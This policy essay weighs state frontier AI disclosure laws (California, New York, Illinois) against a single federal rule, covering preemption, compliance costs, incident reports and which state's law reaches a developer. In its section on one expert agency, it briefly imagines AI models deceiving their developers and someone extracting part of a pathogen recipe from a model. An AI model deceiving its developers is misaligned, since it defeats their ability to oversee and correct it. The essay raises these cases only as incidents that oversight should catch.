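| Frontier AI framework | Anyone | The same document |
| Transparency report | Anyone | The same document |
| Summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
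| Critical safety incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous, aggregated information once a year |

When a developer sells into California, its two public disclosures therefore reach people outside the state, but its two confidential ones do not. This gap is serious because outsiders know least about the unreleased models that the confidential summaries cover.

Other states can close the gap by passing laws of their own. Bradford calls this the de jure form of the effect, while in the de facto form companies change their behaviour without any other government acting. Companies that already meet a strict rule often lobby for it at home so that their competitors have to meet it too. Bradford (2021) explains in *The European Union in a globalised world* that governments also borrow rules because someone else has already drafted them. Copying a requirement for confidential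 reports should create little extra work for developers, because a developer that has investigated an incident and written to California can send much the same report to Texas.

### What gets copied

When states copy one another's laws, disclosure improves only if the law they copy is a good one. Companies have a reason to promote the version they already comply with and to oppose additions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urges states to pass laws that "mirror one another" and warns against "policy creep". *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) sets out this strategy, which he calls reverse federalism, in which matching state laws add up to a national standard before Congress writes one. Other states might then adopt only what the first state's governor was willing to sign. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of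 models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and the state later brought its law into line with California's.

Illinois, however, shows that a state can add to the laws it copies. It added the independent audit that advocates had failed to get into the other two laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Lehane's post, from the week after the governor signed the Illinois law, lists audits among the core elements that states should align on, so at least one large developer has since accepted the addition. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Its *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws.

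A weak copy of a strict state law does less harm than it seems to, at least for public documents. If Ohio passed a watered-down version of California's SB 53, developers would still have to publish what California requires, and Ohioans could still read it. Ohio's officials, however, would receive less detailed confidential reports. Weak copies would do more harm if enough states passed them to persuade Congress that the weak version was the national consensus.

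### States as laboratories

Justice Louis Brandeis gave the idea of states as laboratories its usual form in a 1932 dissent, writing that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and test new social and economic policies without endangering the other states (quoted in Glicksman 2006). Supporters of state AI laws envision one state trying a duty and others watching the results before they adopt it, improve it or leave it alone.

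Romano thought competition exposed regulators' mistakes by driving companies away. With AI disclosure, comparing states' results would expose those mistakes without any company having to move.

The differences among the three frontier laws already allow comparisons. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports in New York and Illinois gives earlier warning than California's, but developers may have to file before anyone understands what went wrong. Illinois and Utah could also try different approaches to audits. Fiefia told the December panel that Utah lawmakers are considering whether to require audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company picks and pays its own auditor. Schruers replied that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures, and suggested building on standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

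Lawmakers also have a way to share what they learn. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead a 12-member task force of younger state legislators that includes Bores. Priestley told Riccardi that the group trades ideas for bills over video calls and group chats. But lobbyists far outnumber them. Of Vermont's 482 registered lobbyists, 166 weighed in on one of Priestley's privacy bills, and like many state legislators, she has another full-time job.

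Comparing states to laboratories gives legislatures too much credit. According to an essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, an experiment requires a clear problem statement, a hypothesis that can be proved wrong, an intervention, data, analysis and ideally a repeat. State laws often provide only the intervention, and then they become permanent.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it to June 30, 2026, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law based on notices. EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. The original may have been a bad law, as some of its critics said, but we can't tell from experience because it never took effect.

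Somebody would have to collect the results of the frontier laws, and the timetable is slow. A legislator in Ohio who wants to compare New York's deadline with California's will have nothing official to compare until New York publishes its first yearly summary in 2028, which will leave out the details of each incident. That is a long wait if Fiefia is right about how long three years is in AI.

There is also no control group. The same few companies will be subject to all three laws and will probably publish one framework for all of them, so if the frameworks improve, nobody will be able to tell which state's wording caused the improvement. A stronger California effect makes the states harder to compare. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes most state AI regulation, made a related point to Congress, though his complaint was about heavy-handed rules. He said the ideal of states as laboratories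 fails when one or two large states in effect set the rule for the whole country (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*).

Comparing developers' frameworks before and after a state law took effect would help show whether strict states raise disclosure, but EU rules may be influencing the same companies at the same time. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the EU's AI rules would change what large American technology companies do outside the EU and what other governments enact.

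Confidential reports are easier to compare, because each state receives its own. If a developer reported the same incident to New York on the third day and to California on the fifteenth, officials could compare the two reports to see what the extra days added. But the officials would have to share the reports with each other, and the public would have to trust their conclusions.

### Pressure on Congress

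State laws can also change what companies want from Congress. E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian made this argument in a 1985 article on how American environmental law became federal. Carmakers would have preferred no regulation, but they feared a growing number of inconsistent and ever stricter state laws more than they feared a single federal law.

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes how carmakers came to ask for national emissions standards. California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to follow. When New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules, the industry asked for national standards. Congress authorised federal emissions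 rules in 1965 and overrode state rules in 1967, but let California seek a waiver to keep its own. By then the industry had learned that it could manage two standards, but not more. Food companies behaved in much the same way in the late 1980s, when many states were considering different nutrition labels.

A hypothetical example shows why companies change their minds about a federal law. Suppose one state's law costs a company 2 units, three mismatched state laws cost it 6, and a single federal law stricter than any of them would cost it 4. The company opposes the federal bill while only one state has a law. Once three states do, it supports the bill, but only if the bill preempts the state laws, since otherwise it would add to the company's costs.

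This mechanism is weaker when states copy each other closely. In the example, complying with all three state laws might cost only 2.5 if they match. The company would then prefer them to a federal law that costs 4, and would lobby for a federal law only if it were weak. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress is most likely to act after conflicting laws have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched, and in September 2025 they found that the feared conflict between state AI laws had not arrived. But fear of future conflict can be enough to make companies seek a federal law. New York and Pennsylvania were only considering emissions rules when the carmakers changed their position, and Lehane's warning about policy creep concerns laws that states haven't passed yet.

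*Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007) uses climate policy to show how state action can lead both industry and advocates of regulation to demand a federal law. Environmentalists and state governments want one that solves a collective action problem and spreads the cost of regulation, while industry wants what the article calls defensive preemption. The law professor Roderick Hills argued the same year that businesses seeking a uniform rule are well able to get Congress's attention, so if courts refuse to read preemption into vague statutes, those businesses will have to ask for it openly and Congress will have to debate it.

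Johnston (2014) gives a rival account of the environmental laws in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*. He argues that older industrial states were already moving toward regulation and gained an advantage by imposing minimum standards on less developed competitors. That motive is probably weaker for frontier AI, because California has less need for a federal law to keep developers from leaving if its own law still covers those that do.

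Still, events so far fit the theory that states provoke federal action. Didech, the Illinois sponsor, told WIRED that laws like his make it "more likely for the federal government to pass something" (interview reposted in ClawdBytes' *Illinois lawmakers just passed America's strongest AI safety bill*, 2026). The California Attorney General wrote to Congress that state laws have often served as the model for federal ones. Lehane, from the industry side, expects that building existing state approaches into a federal bill will make a single national regime easier to establish. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the FRONTIER Act would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws. Members of Congress are bargaining over publication, incident reports and audits because those are the duties in the state laws.

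A strict state law can also prompt Congress to set a weaker standard. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that barred states from requiring such labels and set a far weaker federal standard. Vermont consumers ended up with less information than the state had intended. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk, which made the labeling requirement easy to attack. Frontier AI disclosure has more expert support, so strict state laws on it could be overridden in the same way but would not necessarily be.

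Congress has also shown some reluctance to block state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Preemption that comes with real federal duties is harder to oppose, but it can still leave a gap in oversight. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, objects that the bill as introduced would displace state laws immediately, while the private auditing market meant to oversee developers would take years to set up.

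Butler's preferred compromise is a federal law that matches the strongest state protections and overrides state rules only where the two directly conflict. Companies would get a common standard, but states could still add to it. Companies go to Congress mainly to stop such additions, so they would have less reason to support this law. The federal ceiling they want would end the patchwork of state rules, but it would also stop states from copying each other's additions and trying new ones. If Congress had adopted California's law as a national ceiling in 2025, Illinois could not have added its audit requirement in 2026.

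## The argument for a single national rule

Supporters of a federal ceiling think one state has no business experimenting on companies that serve the whole country, so they see little loss in blocking state experiments. Few of them object to disclosure itself. Rep. Jay Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road" in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and his bill would require published frameworks, audits and incident reports. According to Saxena, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says both large developers and safety advocates already support those duties. Thierer told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that Congress should bar states from regulating frontier models but could write its own transparency requirements.

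Much of the case for preemption concerns AI regulation in general. Thierer complains, for instance, that states define "high risk" AI and a "consequential decision" differently. Those terms come from laws about discrimination in matters such as hiring and lending, and the frontier laws don't depend on them. Warnings that a patchwork of state laws will let China take the lead, or burden start-ups with too much paperwork, are also relevant to disclosure only if they apply to the specific duties at issue here.

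### Costs that fall outside the state

The law and economics scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1984 that states had been exporting the costs of their securities laws, as Ribstein recounts in *Liberty And Disclosure*. A state's securities laws protect investors who live there, so a company with shareholders in several states may have to follow the strictest rule, which isn't necessarily the best one. This is the California effect from the point of view of the people who pay for it. Easterbrook and Fischel thought this export of costs justified federal regulation in the 1930s.

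Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, applies the same reasoning to AI. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, he says a state's authority ends at its border, however large its economy. He recalls that before the Constitution, New York infuriated its neighbours by charging fees on ships passing through its waters. He thinks AI makes such spillovers worse because a developer trains one model and offers it everywhere. A training run can last months, and no company can afford 50 of them. The Supreme Court has let California set conditions for pork from other states. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he distinguishes that case because "a pig is a pig", while a model trained to satisfy one state would differ from one trained to satisfy another. Some Americans might therefore wait longer for a better model, or never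 get it, because of a law they had no vote on.

That is a serious objection to a law that controls how developers train models or whether they may release them. New York's legislature passed a bill close to this, which the state later amended. The three disclosure laws don't require a different model in each state. A developer can train one model, write one framework and post it once.

Disclosure laws still burden people outside the state. Staff time spent on a California filing raises prices everywhere, and a developer that hasn't finished a test it promised in its framework must hold back the model for everyone or break its promise. But outsiders benefit too, since a reader in Texas can read the same framework for free. A legislature that considers only its own residents may therefore require too much disclosure if outsiders bear a larger share of the burdens than they receive of the benefits,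 or too little if the reverse is true.

Ribstein thought Easterbrook and Fischel had the wrong remedy. He argued that the problem came from applying the law of each place where investors live. Like Romano, he wanted companies to choose their own disclosure law, in his case by choosing where to incorporate, so that no state could impose its rules on the others. For frontier AI, this would solve Frazier's problem by giving developers the freedom Fox warned about. Anyone who believes both that states export costs and that companies will disclose too little if they can choose their own law has good reason to prefer a rule from Congress. I find this the most interesting theoretical argument for a national rule, though supporters of such a rule for AI hardly use it.

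### Duplicate reports that don't match

Easterbrook and Fischel also argued that disclosure is more useful when investors can compare companies, which requires a common format. No private company would gain enough from designing one, so government may have to. Frontier AI frameworks are also hard to compare without a common format, and no single developer would gain enough from designing it.

A single regulator could require all developers to report in the same format. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let one official, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, prescribe formats for every report and publication the bill requires. The official would also have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Transparency reports might then list the same kinds of test in the same order, with each model's score beside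 the score that would trigger stronger safeguards. Developers would still choose their own thresholds, but a shared format would make the differences easier to see.

This does not require a federal official, though. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), which predates New York's final amendment, notes that New York authorized its regulators to write rules, while California relies on recommendations to the legislature. If New York prescribed a good format, developers would probably use it nationwide, for the reasons Bradford gives. The risk is that Illinois might later prescribe a different format.

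Existing frontier AI rules differ little. CSIS found that their core duties are largely the same in the United States and abroad. New York's amendment replaced its computing-based definition of a large frontier developer with California's revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says this may make compliance easier for companies that operate in several states.

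Incident deadlines still differ, but a developer that reports to New York within 72 hours can send the same report to California at the same time, 12 days before California's deadline. Deciding whether to report is harder. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's deadline depends on a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company's lawyers may have to make two slightly different judgements about one event while its engineers are still trying to understand it. New York also requires developers to register.

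States could remove most of this duplication by agreeing on one incident form and one place to send it. State insurance regulators have long collected insurers' annual statements on a common form. But an agreement among states lasts only as long as each state keeps to it, and their rules could easily diverge again. New York, for example, could change its filing requirements without Illinois doing the same. Supporters of a national rule therefore have a stronger case about future duplication than about the present amount.

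### One expert agency

Thierer's argument from expertise applies directly to disclosure. He says state officials lack the technical knowledge and classified intelligence that bear on AI safety. He wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to do the work, with more authority and money if they need it. CAISI already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one developer's blueprint that would write the state laws into federal law, preempt the states, and make a stronger CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models.

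Classified information can help officials assess a developer's report. If a developer reports that someone got its model to provide part of a recipe for a pathogen, a federal analyst with the right clearance could find out whether intelligence agencies are already watching that person. An official in California's Office of Emergency Services would normally have to ask, and might not get an answer.

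Another argument for one agency is that it can pool incident reports. If two companies' models deceive their developers in the same way a month apart, whoever reads both reports can warn the rest of the industry. However, the major developers fall under all three state laws, and the duty to report an incident doesn't depend on where it happened, so from January 2027 each of the three states should receive nearly the same reports, apart from differences in timing and legal tests.

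Separate state rules waste effort on duplicate review. Three state agencies will each need people who can tell an alarming report from a routine one, and the companies that write the reports can pay those people far more. I expect one well-staffed office to learn more from the same documents than three understaffed ones. Each additional recipient also increases the risk of theft, because the reports include valuable confidential summaries of what unreleased models can do.

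A central office can share developers' reports with states. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains, and those who opted in could also enforce the law. This gives up some of the secrecy of having a single recipient but lets more people act on the information. The bill also shows that central collection can be useful without barring states from asking for more. A developer could file once with the federal government and answer an extra question from Illinois on a separate page.

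### Who decides how much to know

Frazier's deepest objection to state laws is about consent, and it would remain even if the laws cost nothing. He says catastrophic risks are a national matter, and gives the example of biological weapons, which AI has made easier to develop while defences have lagged behind. An engineered disease that starts in California would spread to other states. People in Ohio have as much at stake as Californians in what developers disclose about such a danger, but they can't vote in California's elections.

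This applies most strongly to details that might help an attacker. When several states set rules for publication, the state that demands the most detail decides how much is published everywhere. That is welcome if the other states required too little, but if the detail helps someone build a weapon, the victims could live anywhere, and other states cannot withdraw what California made public. All three laws now let developers redact for security reasons, so the problem is hypothetical, but a legislature could narrow that exception at any time.

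Congress is better placed than any state to make this choice, since it answers to voters in all of them. It is much less clear what follows when Congress doesn't choose. Frazier denies that federal silence on a national issue invites states to act. Without a federal statute, that position would leave disclosure about catastrophic risk to the companies. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a reply to Frazier and Thierer, argues that the choice between a coherent federal law and a patchwork is false, because the real alternative to state laws was almost no lasting federal law. Congress has since begun work on a serious bill but hasn't passed it.

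Congress could exercise a right to decide nationally by setting a floor, so that right alone is not a reason for a ceiling either. Frazier would let states "specify disclosure obligations in specific contexts", though he means the use of AI within a state rather than the development of frontier models.

### What the patchwork costs

The largest figure in the debate comes from CCIA, the trade group that Schruers heads. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google (CFO Dive). Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by CCIA chief economist Trevor Wagener, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

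Cheaper contracts account for $39 billion of this. Wagener starts with the $1.3 trillion that the government might spend on consultants, accountants and other professional services over ten years. Citing CCIA's own research, he puts the productivity gain for workers who use AI at 15%, and he assumes that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain in productivity, which he expects contractors to pass on in lower prices.

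The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise American GDP in 2035 by 1.5%, or about $660 billion. Wagener estimates gains that build up to that figure year by year, multiplies each one by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects, and adds up the results.

Penn Wharton's projection, as CCIA quotes it, estimates the effect of AI on the economy, not the effect of preemption. Wagener nonetheless labels the higher path in his table "GDP With Federal Preemption" and attributes its entire gain over the official baseline to preemption. This makes sense only if state laws would otherwise wipe out the whole gain. If they would wipe out a tenth of it, the same method gives $56 billion, and if they would wipe out a hundredth, it gives less than $6 billion. CCIA describes several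 ways state laws might slow adoption, such as delayed launches and higher legal risk, but doesn't provide the estimate of their total effect that the calculation needs.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had estimated the saving at up to $269 billion. Wagener also wrote that paper, and comparing the two estimates shows how heavily the total depends on the inputs.

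| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed productivity gain for workers who use AI | 25% | 15% |
| Assumed increase in adoption from uniform rules | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra tax revenue | up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total over ten years | up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled even though Wagener had become less optimistic about how much AI helps each worker. Most of the increase came from a different forecast of AI's effect on GDP. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the savings depend on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

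Even a sound version of this estimate would have little bearing on frontier disclosure. CCIA counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but its data was last updated on July 10 of that year. Newsom signed the first of the three frontier laws in late September, so the count includes none of them. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. Their worry may be justified, but the frontier laws' heavier duties don't apply to small businesses.

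Estimates specific to frontier rules are scarce and much smaller. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with the June 2025 version of the RAISE bill. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. That version was more demanding than the current law and included regular outside audits. Rinehart, who opposed the bill, took the wide range as a sign that nobody could predict its costs.

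Even the top of the range is modest for these companies. At $200 an hour, 2,810 hours cost $562,000. A developer that did all the work separately for each of the three states would spend about $1.7 million, or roughly 0.3% of the revenue of the smallest company with the heavier duties. Replacing the three laws with one equally demanding federal law would save two thirds of that, about $1.1 million. If ten companies were covered, the total saving would be about $11 million in the first year and less in later years. These figures rest on guesses by language models and leave out the cost of any delayed release, so they could be several times too low. Even then, they would be far below CCIA's figure.

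An official estimate for a similar federal duty is lower still. Under President Biden's executive order on AI, the Commerce Department proposed making developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, reports that the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. CCIA and other business groups called that far too low. They may have been right, since official estimates of paperwork are notoriously poor. But they were objecting to a single national rule, and complying with one demanding federal rule can cost more than complying with three easy state ones.

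Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 on the ground that the bill would formalize what it and other AI companies already did. Compliance costs are therefore a weak reason to displace the frontier laws, and expertise and consent are stronger arguments for a national rule.

### Trusting a single regulator

Relying on one expert agency also has risks. A developer that wants a lenient reading of the rules has to persuade only one office, and that office will probably hire from the industry and lose staff to it. When three states have authority, a company that persuades two of them must still satisfy the third. A lone regulator can also be wrong for a long time without anyone exposing the error. Romano made this point about the SEC's ban on earnings forecasts.

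Funding is another weakness, because an agency that receives every report but can't afford to read them falsely reassures the public. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 discussion draft, which preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. But the draft's publication and audit duties, and its broadest limits on state power, would have expired after those three years unless Congress renewed them. States could then have legislated again, but their staff would have had little reason to learn the subject in the meantime.

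An election can quickly change a federal agency's direction. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, including the instruction behind the quarterly reports. A statute is harder to undo, but it can still leave much to whoever runs the agency. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce could raise the computing and revenue thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill requires the under secretary to keep covering developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, but an administration that took a relaxed view of that risk could release companies from their duties without asking Congress. A later administration would need a new statute to extend the law to smaller developers.

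State governments have elections and tight budgets too, but they rarely all change course at once. State laws that stayed in force would keep some information coming if a federal office stopped asking for it. The duplicate work of complying with two extra states' laws would occupy about three employees at each developer in the first year, by Rinehart's highest estimate.

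## Whether developers can choose which state regulates them

Cary expected states to weaken their rules, while Bradford expects strict rules to spread. Both can be right, because they wrote about different connecting rules, the tests that decide which jurisdiction's law covers a company. A company can escape Delaware's corporate law by filing papers in another state, but a carmaker can escape California's emissions standards only by giving up its customers there.

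A state can also regulate companies whose staff and operations are located there. Moving an established laboratory is slow and expensive, and some of its engineers might resign rather than go. But a growing company can put its next office in a laxer state without moving anyone, so competition between states under this rule mainly affects new investment.

| Connecting rule | What a developer must do to escape a strict state | Effect of competition on disclosure |
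|---|---|---|
| Where the company is incorporated | File papers in another state and win any necessary votes | Strong pull downward |
| Where the company works | Move staff and operations, or expand elsewhere | Weaker pull downward |
| Where its customers are | Block users in the state or withhold the model | Little pull downward, and the strictest published rule tends to spread |

### Matching the regulator to the people who benefit

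Fox argued in *Optimal Regulatory Areas for Securities Disclosure* (2003) that the choice among these rules should assign each company to the government whose residents gain most when that company discloses the right amount, since that government has the best reason to get the level right.

For securities, Fox argues, those residents are mostly founders and workers rather than investors. Capital moves so freely that investors earn roughly the same risk-adjusted return wherever they put their money. If better disclosure makes a company more valuable, new investors pay more for its shares. Founders gain by selling their shares at a higher price, and workers gain because wages tend to rise where capital is well used. Both groups usually live where the company operates, so Fox wants its location to decide who regulates it. He would judge location by the headquarters, the concentration of staff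 and equipment, and where the founders lived when they started the company. He warns Canada against using the place of incorporation, which would amount to issuer choice because companies could incorporate in whichever province had the rules they liked and do business anywhere in the country.

The same principle leads to a different rule for frontier AI. Safety disclosure mainly benefits people whom a model might harm, and few of them work for a developer. A rule based on where a developer has customers lets more of those people's governments regulate it than a rule based on where it has offices. Customers are still an imperfect match for the people at risk, because someone who has never used a chatbot can catch a disease engineered with a model's help.

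Fox also explains why a small jurisdiction that regulates only its own companies will require too little disclosure. If Ohio makes its steelmakers reveal their profit margins, competitors in Pennsylvania learn from the filings, but Ohio's steelmakers learn nothing in return. Ohio's legislature considers the harm to its own companies but not the benefit to Pennsylvania's.

A customer-based rule removes much of this bias, because every steelmaker that sells in Ohio has to file and Ohio's own companies can read the filings. Fox rejected the nearest equivalent in securities law, a rule based on where shareholders live, partly because you can't tell from shareholders' addresses which companies compete with each other. But a developer that sells its models in California does compete with the developers based there.

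Fox found no case for returning American securities disclosure to the states. He pointed out that most states trade heavily with the rest of the country and that companies centred elsewhere do much of the business in a typical state. Both points apply to AI. He also saw no strong evidence that state regulators would respond better to their residents than federal ones would. Frontier AI looks different here, since three states have passed disclosure laws and Congress has passed none. But a customer-based rule normally subjects a company to several states' laws at once, and Fox warned that a company regulated by several governments is less likely to disclose too little and more likely to have to disclose too much.

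### Whom the three laws cover

None of the three state laws depends on where a developer is incorporated, so a developer gains nothing under them by reincorporating in Nevada. The laws differ in how they treat location.

California's statute, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no clause about where a frontier developer works or sells. Read literally, it would cover a laboratory in Texas with no customers in California.

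New York's law is narrower, because the duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A large developer may not do any of those things in New York without filing a statement about its ownership and offices and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* contains a similar ban, starting in January 2027, but its definitions, like California's, don't require a model to have any connection with the state.

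The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's client note *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's law as applying to developers that make their models available there. That covers the major developers, but the law applies to each model separately. Suppose a company sells one model in New York and trains a more powerful one in Texas that only its Texas staff use. Under the law's wording, the second model is not covered until the company releases it in New York. To keep it outside the law, the company would also have to prevent staff in its New York office from using it, since their use would probably count as operating the model partly in the state.

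This gap affects the confidential reports on internal use, because they concern models that may have no customers. A customer-based rule is much better at getting developers to publish documents about released models than at getting them to report on unreleased ones. California and Illinois have no such clause, so their laws appear to cover the Texan model too, if the Constitution allows it.

The laws give developers one limited choice of regulator. California's Office of Emergency Services may approve a federal incident-reporting rule, and a developer may then follow that rule instead of the state's. The federal rule must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and breaking it also violates California law. New York has a similar provision but requires a copy of each report. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule also required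 comparable audits. Unlike Romano's issuer choice, these provisions don't let companies pick a weaker regime.

Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), came closer to her idea. The bill, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published safety documents. A developer could meet the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

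SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A federal agency could therefore relieve a developer of some of the law's duties by writing incompatible terms into a contract, but a developer couldn't create this exemption on its own.

### What leaving would cost

To keep a released model entirely outside New York's law, a developer would have to develop it elsewhere, run it only on computers outside the state and block users there. It might also have to restrict where its business customers sell products built on the model. If an Ohio software company sells such a product in Manhattan, the model is arguably still operating in New York.

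A rough calculation shows why a developer would rather comply with a state's law than leave the state. A company with $500 million in revenue, all of it American and spread evenly by population, would lose about $60 million a year by blocking California, which has about 12% of the country's people. Rinehart's highest estimate for complying with New York's earlier bill was about $562,000 in the first year. On those figures, leaving costs roughly a hundred times as much as complying. The comparison leaves out the loss from what competitors might learn from the disclosures, but that loss would have to be enormous to close the gap. The laws also let developers redact trade secrets.

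A developer can avoid the transparency report by withholding a model from everyone, which is easier than withholding it from one state. The developer must still file California's confidential reports if it uses the model itself, and few companies would give up a model's sales to avoid publishing a summary.

Staying and refusing to comply would be much cheaper. Illinois can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its statement, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lists the same amount for New York. That comes to $365,000 a year in each state, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs. For missing reports or false statements, an attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that earns billions could still afford to treat the fines as a fee. But both states will publish a list of the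 developers that have filed, so the company's absence would be easy to notice.

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer leaving a state, or pulling a model from one, because of these laws. This is weak evidence that developers won't do so, since two of the three laws haven't taken effect yet.

Companies have left California and Delaware over other matters, and they usually moved whatever was easiest to move. In 2024, Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware judge struck down his $56 billion pay package at Tesla, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk to move X and SpaceX headquarters to Texas*. Later that year he announced that SpaceX's headquarters would leave California after the state passed a law on gender identity, but it was unclear how many jobs would follow. Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021, and Musk said two years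 later that California would remain its engineering hub. More recently, a proposed California wealth tax prompted several billionaires to move companies out of the state. Google's founders moved companies including those that manage their yachts, according to heise's *Missing Link*.

A frontier developer that moved its headquarters out of California would still have to follow SB 53, but the prospect of losing its jobs and taxes might influence legislators. California has many AI jobs to lose. It had 15.7% of American AI job postings in 2024, compared with 8.8% for Texas and 5.8% for New York, according to the announcement of SB 53 (Governor of California, 2025).

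### States that count only their own costs and benefits

A state with many AI jobs bears a larger share of the cost of disclosure than its share of the population, and a state with many users but no developers bears a smaller one. The earlier invented example can show how this affects their laws. In it, one more unit of disclosure is worth 14 − *d* to the whole country and costs it *d*, so the best level is 7.

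Suppose a state receives a share *b* of the benefit and bears a share *c* of the cost, and its legislature ignores everyone else. It adds disclosure until its own benefit from another unit equals its own cost:

*b*(14 − *d*) = *cd*, which gives *d* = 14*b* / (*b* + *c*).

Only the ratio of the two shares matters. A state with 1% of the benefit and 1% of the cost chooses 7, the same as a perfect national legislature would. A small state therefore isn't biased merely because it is small, as long as it ignores outsiders' costs as readily as their safety. (The earlier figure of 5.2 for California assumed a legislator who ignored outsiders' safety but counted their costs.)

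| Who chooses | Share of benefit | Share of cost | Level chosen | Loss to the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that hosts many developers | 12% | 24% | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| State with many users and few developers | 6% | 3% | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| State with equal shares | any | the same | 7 | 0 |
| The company itself | – | – | 3 | 16 |

The shares are illustrative. Nobody has measured California's share of the cost, but it is probably higher than the state's share of AI job postings, because frontier development is more concentrated than AI work in general.

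If both the host state and the user state pass laws, a developer that publishes one framework for the whole country has to meet the stricter standard, a disclosure level of 9.3. This is as far above the best level as the host state's rule alone would be below it. The country loses 5.4 in either case, about a third of what it loses when companies decide for themselves how much to disclose.

The overshoot can get worse as more states legislate, because the strictest of 20 laws will usually be stricter than the strictest of three. A strict state rule is no better than the company's own choice once it reaches level 11, which a state would choose if its share of the benefit were about 3.7 times its share of the cost. A state with 6% of the benefit and 1% of the cost would choose level 12, and the country would lose 25, which is worse than having no law.

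How closely a state's share of the costs of disclosure matches its share of the benefits depends on who ends up paying. If developers pass their costs on through higher prices or later releases, people pay roughly in proportion to how much they use AI, and each state's two shares move closer together. If shareholders and engineers pay, the costs stay concentrated in a few places, and states without developers can demand expensive disclosures at almost no cost to their own residents.

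The state laws passed so far loosely fit the example. Of the three states, California has the most AI jobs and passed the mildest frontier law, while New York set a shorter reporting deadline and Illinois added an audit requirement. But three laws are too few to establish a pattern, and California has since passed audit laws too.

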